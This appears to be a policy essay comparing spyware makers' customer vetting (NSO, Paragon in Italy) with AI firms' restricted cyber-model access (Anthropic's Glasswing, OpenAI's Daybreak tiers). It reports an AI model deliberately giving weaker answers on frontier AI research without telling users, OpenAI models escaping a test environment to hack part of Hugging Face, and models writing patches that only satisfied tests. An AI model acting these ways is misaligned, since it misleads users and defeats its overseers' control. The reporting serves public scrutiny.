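In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that Judge Hamilton ruled this excessive and cut it to $4 million, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. In June 2026 WhatsApp returned to court with evidence of 23 new accounts that its investigator linked to NSO. In October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt because WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, explains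 that WhatsApp feared those details would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

Victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Between June 2020 and November 2021, someone used Pegasus at least 226 times against staff of El Faro, an independent news outlet in El Salvador. The attacks became more frequent just before El Faro published major investigations, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). The journalists asked a US court to make NSO name the customer behind the attacks. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on September 30, 2026, and the journalists' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute intend to appeal.

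### Paragon in Italy

Italy is a harder test of vetting than El Salvador or Dubai. Paragon accepted it as a customer, and a careful seller would have done the same. Italy is a democracy and a member of the European Union, and its law limits spyware use in criminal cases to serious offences and requires a judge's approval.

On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 users, several of them in Italy, that someone had probably targeted them with Graphite. Apple separately warned one iPhone user there in November 2024 and another in April 2025. Some of the people warned in Italy worked for groups that rescue migrants at sea or criticise the government's treatment of them. Two worked at Fanpage, a news site that had reported on links between extremists and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party.

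| Target | Evidence | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founders of a sea rescue group | WhatsApp warnings, and traces of Graphite on both phones | Italian intelligence |
| David Yambio, a refugee advocate | Apple warning, and traces of spyware that researchers could not link to a product | Italian intelligence targeted him, but nobody has publicly tied it to these traces |
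| Francesco Cancellato, editor of Fanpage | WhatsApp warning, and confirmation by prosecutors in 2026 | Unknown |
| Ciro Pellegrino, journalist at Fanpage | Apple warning, and traces of an attack with Graphite | Unknown |
| A European journalist who has stayed anonymous | Apple warning, and traces of a Graphite infection | Unknown, but apparently the same customer that targeted Pellegrino |

The government first denied any knowledge of the affair. A week later a minister, Luca Ciriani, confirmed the contract with Paragon. He told parliament that it was for fighting terrorism and other threats to national security and that the government had "rigorously respected" the law, SecurityWeek reported.

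In June 2025 the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services acknowledged that the services had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia. The committee considered the surveillance lawful and said the services had been interested in the two men's possible links to irregular immigration, not their activism. The Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware* notes that surveillance of the group had continued under three prime ministers from different political camps.

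The committee also concluded that the services had not spied on Cancellato, and doubted that Graphite had infected the editor's phone. In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed the hack, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026). The prosecutors have not publicly identified the customer responsible.

Paragon had offered to help check whether someone had used Graphite on Cancellato's phone, and says it cancelled Italy's contracts because the authorities refused. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reports that the agency coordinating Italy's intelligence services said such a check would expose its activities to a private company and hurt its reputation with foreign services. The agency also denied that Paragon had ended the contracts on its own. The committee said it had searched the Paragon databases itself and considered that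 just as good as the check Paragon offered.

Paragon has since become less helpful. *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had not answered formal requests that Italian magistrates had sent to Israel. Rescue groups may also have remained targets after the contracts ended. In November 2026 the group Sea-Watch announced that forensic tests had found spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, its spokesperson in Italy. The spyware was apparently a different product, according to *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026), and nobody has established who installed it or when.

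### Paragon in the United States

In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have used to abuse human rights. The immigration enforcement agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, and the White House paused the contract for review. An American investment firm bought Paragon in December 2024. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025, after the Italian cases had become public.

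### The case for selling it

Spyware companies and their customers say the software saves lives. NSO credits Pegasus with stopping terrorist attacks and breaking up child abuse rings, and Mexican officials have said it helped them catch the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. Some of these claims are surely true, because spyware lets police read encrypted messages that they cannot read any other way.

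The public cases also don't show how common misuse is. Citizen Lab and Amnesty mostly examine the phones of people who have received a warning or suspect that someone is watching them, and drug traffickers rarely submit theirs. An agency might use spyware against hundreds of criminals for every journalist. Outsiders can't check because agencies keep the total number of targets secret.

Vetting did some good. NSO says it has turned down hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and without any rule its spyware would have reached more governments and perhaps criminals. But a government that one company refuses can try another. Citizen Lab's *Paragon's Spyware* lists nine other companies whose products the lab had already found being abused, the first in 2012.

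### Why vetting the buyer did not control the use

Vetting happens before the sale, but misuse depends on which phones the agency targets afterwards. The same anti-corruption bureau can investigate both crooked officials and opposition politicians. Poland's anti-corruption bureau requested the surveillance of Brejza. He says his opponents found nothing incriminating, so they altered some of his messages, which national television then broadcast.

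A contract that limits spyware to crime and terrorism does little to prevent its use against journalists and dissidents, because the customer decides who counts as a criminal or a threat. Italy could spy on Casarini and Caccia without breaking its own rules because its intelligence services connected sea rescue with illegal immigration, and illegal immigration with national security.

Sellers can't easily enforce the contract either. Paragon's spyware, Graphite, reportedly keeps detailed logs, but they are stored on the customer's premises, so Paragon needed Italy's permission to investigate how Italy had used it. When Italy refused, the only sanction Paragon had left was to end the contract and lose the revenue. NSO's system was more centralised, which should have made checks easier, but NSO still had to choose between the interests of a paying government and those of a stranger.

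Governments also change during a contract, so a review of the government that signs it is a poor guide to what its successor will do. Citizen Lab points to Mexico, where researchers linked abuses of Pegasus to two successive governments.

Secrecy weakened the outside checks that might have made up for some of this. Rijtano reports that victims in Spain and Hungary cannot learn who spied on them or why, because the authorities cite national security. In 2023 the European Parliament recommended that governments notify people they had put under surveillance, and that the EU fund victims' legal costs and an independent forensic laboratory. Three years later, none of this has happened. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) revealed that someone had used Pegasus against Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the committee that drew up the recommendations, while the committee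 was at work.

Greece has gone furthest. In February 2026 a court there convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, which sold the Predator spyware. Their sentences are on hold while they appeal. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe, but the people who ordered the surveillance remain unidentified.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Spyware gives its customers a lasting advantage even though each flaw it exploits is short-lived. In early 2025, Apple released an update that fixed the flaw Graphite used on iPhones. WhatsApp blocked Pegasus in 2019, but its maker, NSO, found another way through WhatsApp even after WhatsApp sued. Customers pay for continued access to phones, and the supplier replaces each method that stops working. An agency that gets every new AI model early has a similar lasting advantage, even though each head start is temporary.

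The agency also decides what to use it against. A government with privileged access to AI can stretch the word "threat" to cover a rescue group as easily as Italy did. An AI company that tries to prevent this by contract, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, faces some of the same difficulties as Paragon.

The comparison with spyware is much weaker when a software company or a hospital gets early access. Spyware is made for attack and cannot repair anything. It works only while the flaws it exploits stay open, so its sellers profit from keeping everyone's phones vulnerable. An AI model that finds a flaw can also help fix it, and the company that wrote the program usually wants it fixed. The record of Pegasus is a good reason to worry about early access for police and intelligence agencies, but it does little to justify denying that access to the maker of a web browser.

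Spyware is also easier for outsiders to detect because it has to enter the target's phone, which is how Apple, WhatsApp and Citizen Lab caught it. An agency that uses AI to search records it already holds touches nothing the target owns, so there is no phone to test. However, an AI company that runs the model on its own computers can see what customers ask it to do. If the government runs the model on a classified network, the company loses that view and would need the government's permission to look, as Paragon did in Italy.

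## Project Glasswing: a company chooses who may use its strongest model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it would not sell to the public. The company said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Like the spyware makers, Anthropic was vetting customers for a dangerous tool, but most of these customers were companies rather than governments.

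Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of Mythos Preview's early finds. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Maintainers have since patched all of them.

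Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. In June it estimated that similar models were 6 to 12 months away. Glasswing was an attempt to repair the most important software before those models arrived.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic's launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. The others were the hardware makers Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, for a total of about 50 besides Anthropic.

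Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. At those prices, a scan that read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million tokens of analysis would cost $3,750, which is trivial for Microsoft but not for a volunteer.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, industries that had few members in the first group. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

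Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours widely used software, which makes sense if one patch can protect all its users. It does little for a town's water supplier, whose failure would be terrible for the town but would affect far fewer people.

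Partners agreed to use the model for defensive work and to share what they learned where they could. The June members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list them. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview then.

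The maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, got less direct help. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source foundations and let maintainers apply for access. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of them volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

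In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects that sign up free, regular scans by its strongest models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had enough people to check only about 6,000. These projects can get results sooner but have to do more of the checking themselves.

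### From one withheld model to a standing tier

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but that it wanted everyone to have models of that class eventually. Nine weeks later, it released a model of that class in two versions.

| Date in 2026 | Public version | Version for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | None | Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
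| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a Fable user asks for help with hacking or certain kinds of biology, an older model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that these safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 omits some of the safeguards. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions temporarily in June, but it released its next model in two versions again.

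For most work, then, the head start lasted nine weeks. A lawyer or a biologist studying birds can now use the same model as JPMorganChase. The advantage that is still reserved is much narrower than it was in April, but it has lasted longer. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) confirms that the company's public models still blocked most cyber work in October.

That month Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme for security professionals and created three tiers:

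| Tier | Who can apply | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of finding flaws | Investigate attacks, study malicious programs, find and confirm flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also carry out authorised test attacks |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations allowed to test systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfers | Work with the fewest restrictions |

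In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports on a test Anthropic published of how much the tiers differ. Anthropic asked the model to carry out multi-stage attacks. The public version refused at the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34, as often as it did with no safeguards.

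The gap in this test exists because Anthropic restricts who may use the capability, so it won't close as models improve. In the earlier example of a six-month lag, everyone eventually got capability A. Here, unverified users have a model with the capability, but safeguards block them from using that capability, and the same may be true of the next model. They will get the capability only if Anthropic relaxes the safeguards or another developer offers a similar model without them.

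Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier, and all three tiers include "new models moving forward". The one-off window has therefore become an ongoing advantage, at least for cyber work. But the list is no longer closed, and a regional hospital or a single researcher can now apply. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within days. If any competent defender can join a tier, it is much less likely to entrench its first members.

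Anthropic wrote in June that it hoped to enable "a permanent advantage for defenders". If that means software with so few flaws that attackers struggle, everyone benefits. It could also mean that approved organisations always have better tools than everyone else, which would protect the public only if those organisations used the tools on the public's behalf.

### What the numbers count

The published results range from 217 to 129,000 because they measure different things.

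| Figure | What it counts | Software |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | High- or critical-severity flaws found by May 22 | Partners' own |
| At least 129,000 | Verified flaws of any severity, April to July | Partners' own |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws found by November 2, before checking | Open source |
| 5,087 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Open source |
| 629 | Flaws patched after a report | Open source |
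| 217 | Flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | Open source |

The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because companies have good reason to keep flaws secret until they have patched them. The count of 129,000 flaws also comes from a survey that only some partners answered. About 33,000 of those flaws were of high or critical severity. Fewer than half of the partners in the survey told Anthropic how many flaws they had patched.

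The open-source figures are easier to check. Anthropic publishes a ledger that lists many of its findings, including some whose details are still secret. Each entry has a hash of the flaw's details. When Anthropic reveals the flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed.

In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, used the ledger in a harsh review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which points out that only 217 findings were marked fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had reported another 4,866 findings to maintainers, but these were not marked fixed, and it had yet to report 193 more.

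The 217 are about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. VulnCheck instead divides by all 37,966 findings, which gives a rate below 0.6%. That comparison is unfair because most of those findings are what Anthropic calls "candidates", meaning any crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

Even 4% is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 patched flaws there, a count that includes flaws maintainers fixed without replying to Anthropic. VulnCheck also found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is an undercount. The fairer figure, based on the 629 patched flaws, is about 12% of those reported, which still leaves seven out of eight without a known patch.

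Duplicates in the ledger, which are flaws that Anthropic itself had recorded twice, rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. The rise suggests that some maintainers had to read several reports about the same bug. It doesn't show how often others find the same flaws, though VulnCheck treats it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing them while Anthropic waited.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2% as real. This rate includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix, and it covers only a sixth of all findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was less impressed with the 45 reports he received. Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed checking. One project is a small sample,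 and curl's code has had years of unusually close scrutiny. But his experience shows that unreviewed findings can waste a lot of maintainers' time even when most reviewed findings are real.

### Who else the fixes protected

Firefox is the best example of a benefit to outsiders. Its developer, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Mythos Preview, and everyone who installs that version gets the fixes. Anthropic also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a program that encrypts connections for billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, and wolfSSL's maintainers patched it. Users of both programs benefited without needing access to Mythos Preview, which supports Anthropic's decision to start with organisations whose software many others rely on.

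There is much less evidence that the fixes prevented attacks. By November attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but prompt patching could produce the same result. Attackers also ignore most flaws that humans find. Todd cites a count showing that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws from the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. A fair test would compare similar systems with and without the patches, and Anthropic has not published one.

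In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that partners had uncovered many flaws but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It started a programme that sends engineers to help infrastructure operators protect the machines that run power grids, water systems and transport. These operators repair flaws slowly, so a head start of a few months is too short for them, and the help arrived six months after the first partners got Mythos Preview.

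AI can also write patches, but it is less reliable at this than at finding flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. A patch counted as a success if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added checks that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The six flaws were unusually complex and both models are weaker than Mythos, so results may be better with simpler flaws or with Mythos. Still, the weak results help explain why finding more flaws did not quickly lead to more fixes.

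### Whether public models find the same flaws

Sceptics argued in April that Anthropic had mostly spent a lot of computing power on a search older models could also have done. If a cheap public model could find everything that Mythos found, restricting Mythos would inconvenience defenders without stopping attackers.

They were partly right. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting what they found. Customers using the public Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports. These companies had paid staff to fix their own code and didn't need to persuade a stranger to do it. For ordinary flaws, having someone available to fix them seems to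 matter more than having the strongest model.

VulnCheck found that another security company, AISLE, had discovered and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Several other patches in Anthropic's ledger predate its reports, so someone else may have found those flaws independently.

Mozilla, however, found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. After spotting a suspicious line of code, an attacker still has to build a working attack, which is harder.

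None of this directly measures how many flaws Mythos found that a public model would miss. Mozilla's tests used different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have become better at using AI between tests. A cleaner experiment would give both models the same code and budget, then count the flaws that both found. Until someone does this at scale, the best reading is that Mythos had a real advantage with difficult flaws and attacks, and a much smaller one with the ordinary flaws that make up most of a maintainer's workload.

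### Early sight, large firms and private discretion

In June the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticized Anthropic's approach. Its *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies and distracts them from repairing infrastructure. It notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control over models.

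Other critics had gone further in April, predicting that the public would never again have access to the best model of the day and that this would irreversibly shift power to those who had it. They argued that democracy depends partly on rulers needing ordinary people, and that AI only a few can use may reduce that need.

Fable 5 weakened the prediction within nine weeks by giving the public the same underlying model. OpenAI had also set a precedent for reversal in 2019, when it withheld its early language model GPT-2 and then released it in full later that year. But the critics had allowed for a public version with reduced abilities, and their prediction has held so far for cyber work. They also did not think releasing everything at once would necessarily be wise.

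One worry is that partners learn about other organizations' weaknesses first. Anthropic let them scan open-source systems as well as their own products, so a partner could find a flaw in code that its competitors also use and exploit it before the public heard about it. No public evidence suggests that any partner has done so. Anthropic also knows about thousands of possible flaws that it has not yet reported.

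Anthropic has a sound reason for secrecy, since publishing a flaw before it is patched would help attackers. Software companies normally disclose a flaw about 90 days after discovering it. Anthropic plans to shorten this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Its public ledger is also more open than the US government's process for secret flaws, which does not reveal how many the government holds. But the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic itself finds in open-source software, and its partners publish no equivalent list of what they find in other people's code.

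Another worry is that Glasswing helps large companies stay large. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are also major investors in Anthropic. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early experience with Mythos could help them sell more. Smaller security firms had to wait until October to apply for the new Defense Access tier.

A repair to Windows or the iPhone protects many more people than a repair to a small firm's product. This was a good reason to include Microsoft and Apple at the beginning, but a weaker reason to include a bank or to keep smaller security firms waiting for six months. Anthropic's wider tiers address much of this objection, although the first partners' products and staff may continue to benefit from the six-month head start.

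The most lasting problem is that Anthropic makes the decisions. It wrote the selection test, estimated how many people an attack might affect, and chose among applicants that included its own customers, investors and competitors. The Stimson Center fears that less well-meaning companies could follow this example and control who gets AI and what answers it gives them.

Anthropic can reply that somebody had to decide quickly and that there was no law on how to do so. The company said that neither it nor any other company that it knew of had safeguards good enough for a public release. The Stimson Center does not accuse Anthropic of malice, and concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for the first model of its kind. But the center would not be satisfied if Washington took over the decision, because it fears government control of access for the same reasons.

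Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be best placed to run this work. Under the October tiers, Anthropic still decided who got access, with the US government helping to review applicants for the top tier. Organisations in all three tiers must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it planned an alternative that would not require data retention. Anthropic can therefore see its customers' activity, as Paragon could not in Italy, but this monitoring restrains only the users of Mythos and not Anthropic, which chooses them.

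### The hidden limits in Fable 5

A dispute over Fable 5 showed how a private company can use its discretion over a model. In one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety report, known as a system card, the developer disclosed that Fable would give a weaker answer when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Users would not be told, although the limits on hacking and biology came with a visible notice.

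Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that with these limits it would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. If those developers had seen a refusal, they would presumably have known to rephrase the request or use another model.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours, AI researchers were accusing Anthropic of sabotaging their work. A researcher who gets a deliberately poor answer may conclude that an idea does not work, and has no reason to check whether the model's output was limited. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. People who usually agree with Anthropic about safety also criticized the policy.

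Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. It revised the system card on June 11. No regulator or court was involved. Public criticism worked quickly because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though only deep in a long document, and because it had customers to lose. Another company might not disclose such a policy, or might not have customers to lose.

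The reversal made the restriction visible to users but did not remove it. Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried, and that objection still applies. The restriction affects a small share of traffic, but this is only partly reassuring because the few people who develop frontier models are Anthropic's main competitors. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that keeps this use for itself can reach the next model sooner, and then decide again who may use it.

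## OpenAI's verified access and the attempt to define a defender

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it chose. OpenAI instead lets anyone apply for its restricted cyber capabilities, then checks who they are and what they want to do. OpenAI began this approach in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, with a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

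OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Either a programmer or a criminal could type that, so OpenAI decided to check the person making the request as well as the request itself.

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI published *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which promised "clear, objective criteria" and increasingly automatic checks. OpenAI thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", a principle that sounds like a reply to Anthropic. In August it split the programme, by then part of a range of security products called Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red.

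By early September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces (shared company accounts), according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is about ten times the size of Glasswing in June, though one organisation may have several workspaces. The approved users included cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

### What an applicant has to prove

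An individual must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak, and pay for a ChatGPT plan. OpenAI also requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, not a passkey saved on a phone. The key is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy, so a thief who steals the password still can't get in.

A company called Persona then checks the applicant's identity. The check uses a government ID and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

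Organisations apply by a different route, through an administrator. The first question in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* is whether the applicant is a government body or working on behalf of one. Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI separately checks its eligibility and suitability, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Buying other OpenAI products doesn't guarantee approval.

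Everyone must agree to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use, and whether the applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An automated check can compare a face with a passport, but the last criterion requires judgment, and in applying it OpenAI is still choosing its defenders, much as Anthropic did.

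### What each tier unlocks

The tiers mostly change how often a model refuses. These were the rules in late November 2026:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
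| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what this meant under the programme's earlier levels. OpenAI asked for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused, but the version for verified users wrote the code. The verified version refused to run it against a live website. Only the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, carried out the attack, on a test server.

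OpenAI later measured how often its models answer advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0%. Blue is meant for ordinary defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious programs and investigating break-ins. OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with work outside that purpose, so the 2.0% is a poor measure of Blue's value for ordinary defence.

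At that point, the main benefit of Red access was fewer refusals rather than greater ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into attacks, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, seems to give the top tier greater ability as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

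Blue has also fallen behind. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the 6.1 and 6.2 models they are generally treated like the public. OpenAI says it is working to extend the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. By the time it does, Red users may have something newer, and the rolling lag would then recur inside the programme.

Most individuals cannot catch up by moving to the Red tier. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could have either tier. By late November only organisations could apply for Red, though OpenAI had made exceptions for some individuals.

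### Monitoring and losing access

OpenAI still uses automated systems to check approved users' activity for anything suspicious. In May it said it would continue to block verified users who tried to steal passwords, deploy malicious programs or attack other people's systems. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added closer monitoring and tighter account security. By default, an organisation can connect its own software to that model only from internet addresses it has registered with OpenAI.

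Some of this monitoring is aimed at the model itself. In the summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI code. Johnson reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident so that it would respect limits on what it may access. Vetting customers does not reduce this risk, because even an honest bank could lose control of a model, which might then attack the wrong system.

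Monitoring also creates a conflict of interest. In late October OpenAI told Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their session data "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some were furious because they sell security services and feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI corrected the message within days. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at the company, said users could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse, but users have to trust OpenAI to keep the two uses separate.

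An individual can lose access by switching off the required security settings, losing their last qualifying key or cancelling the paid plan. Fixing the problem doesn't restore access automatically, so the user has to apply again. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the identity check or explain why someone failed it.

OpenAI has also removed some Blue users' access by mistake, because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply under the current rules. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that OpenAI had found them ineligible in the new check after more than a month of approved use. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether that result was right, and even objective criteria can be useless to a rejected applicant who never learns which one they failed.

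### Three degrees of access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the policy theory behind such schemes. It proposes that AI developers use differential access to tilt the balance towards defence, with three approaches that become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote access.** The developer encourages wide use of capabilities that carry little risk.
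- **Manage access.** The developer controls who can use riskier capabilities.
- **Deny by default.** The developer withholds the most dangerous capabilities and makes exceptions for selected defenders.

Even the strictest approach gives defenders priority. OpenAI's programme roughly fits this scale. Its ordinary models with standard safeguards are close to the first approach, Blue is managed access, and GPT-6 Cyber is close to denial by default.

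The institute wants developers to consider a defender's role and its maturity, meaning how well it can already handle security work. These criteria can conflict. A rural hospital has a vital role but very little maturity, while a large security company is mature but may protect only clients who can pay. A developer worried about misuse will prefer the mature applicant because it can keep the model secure and is less likely to cause an accident, so the organisations that are already best protected are the easiest to approve.

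Independent researchers are even harder to classify. They have no institution or security department for a developer to assess, yet many of them find flaws that a product's makers missed.

Ranking defenders also concentrates power in whoever does the ranking. The institute later proposed a federal programme, which could reach small utilities that no AI company would pursue as customers. But it would also give the government more influence over who counts as a defender, including whether people who investigate the government qualify.

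### Access without the staff to use it

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, describes the "trailing-edge organisations" that such a ranking is likely to leave at the bottom. They rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Many hospitals, small banks and local utilities fit the description.

Neglecting security can be a reasonable gamble when attackers have better targets. Suppose an attack on a small hospital has a 5% chance of yielding a $100,000 ransom. The expected gain is $5,000, so an attacker who must spend $20,000 on skilled labour will leave the hospital alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable even though nothing at the hospital has changed.

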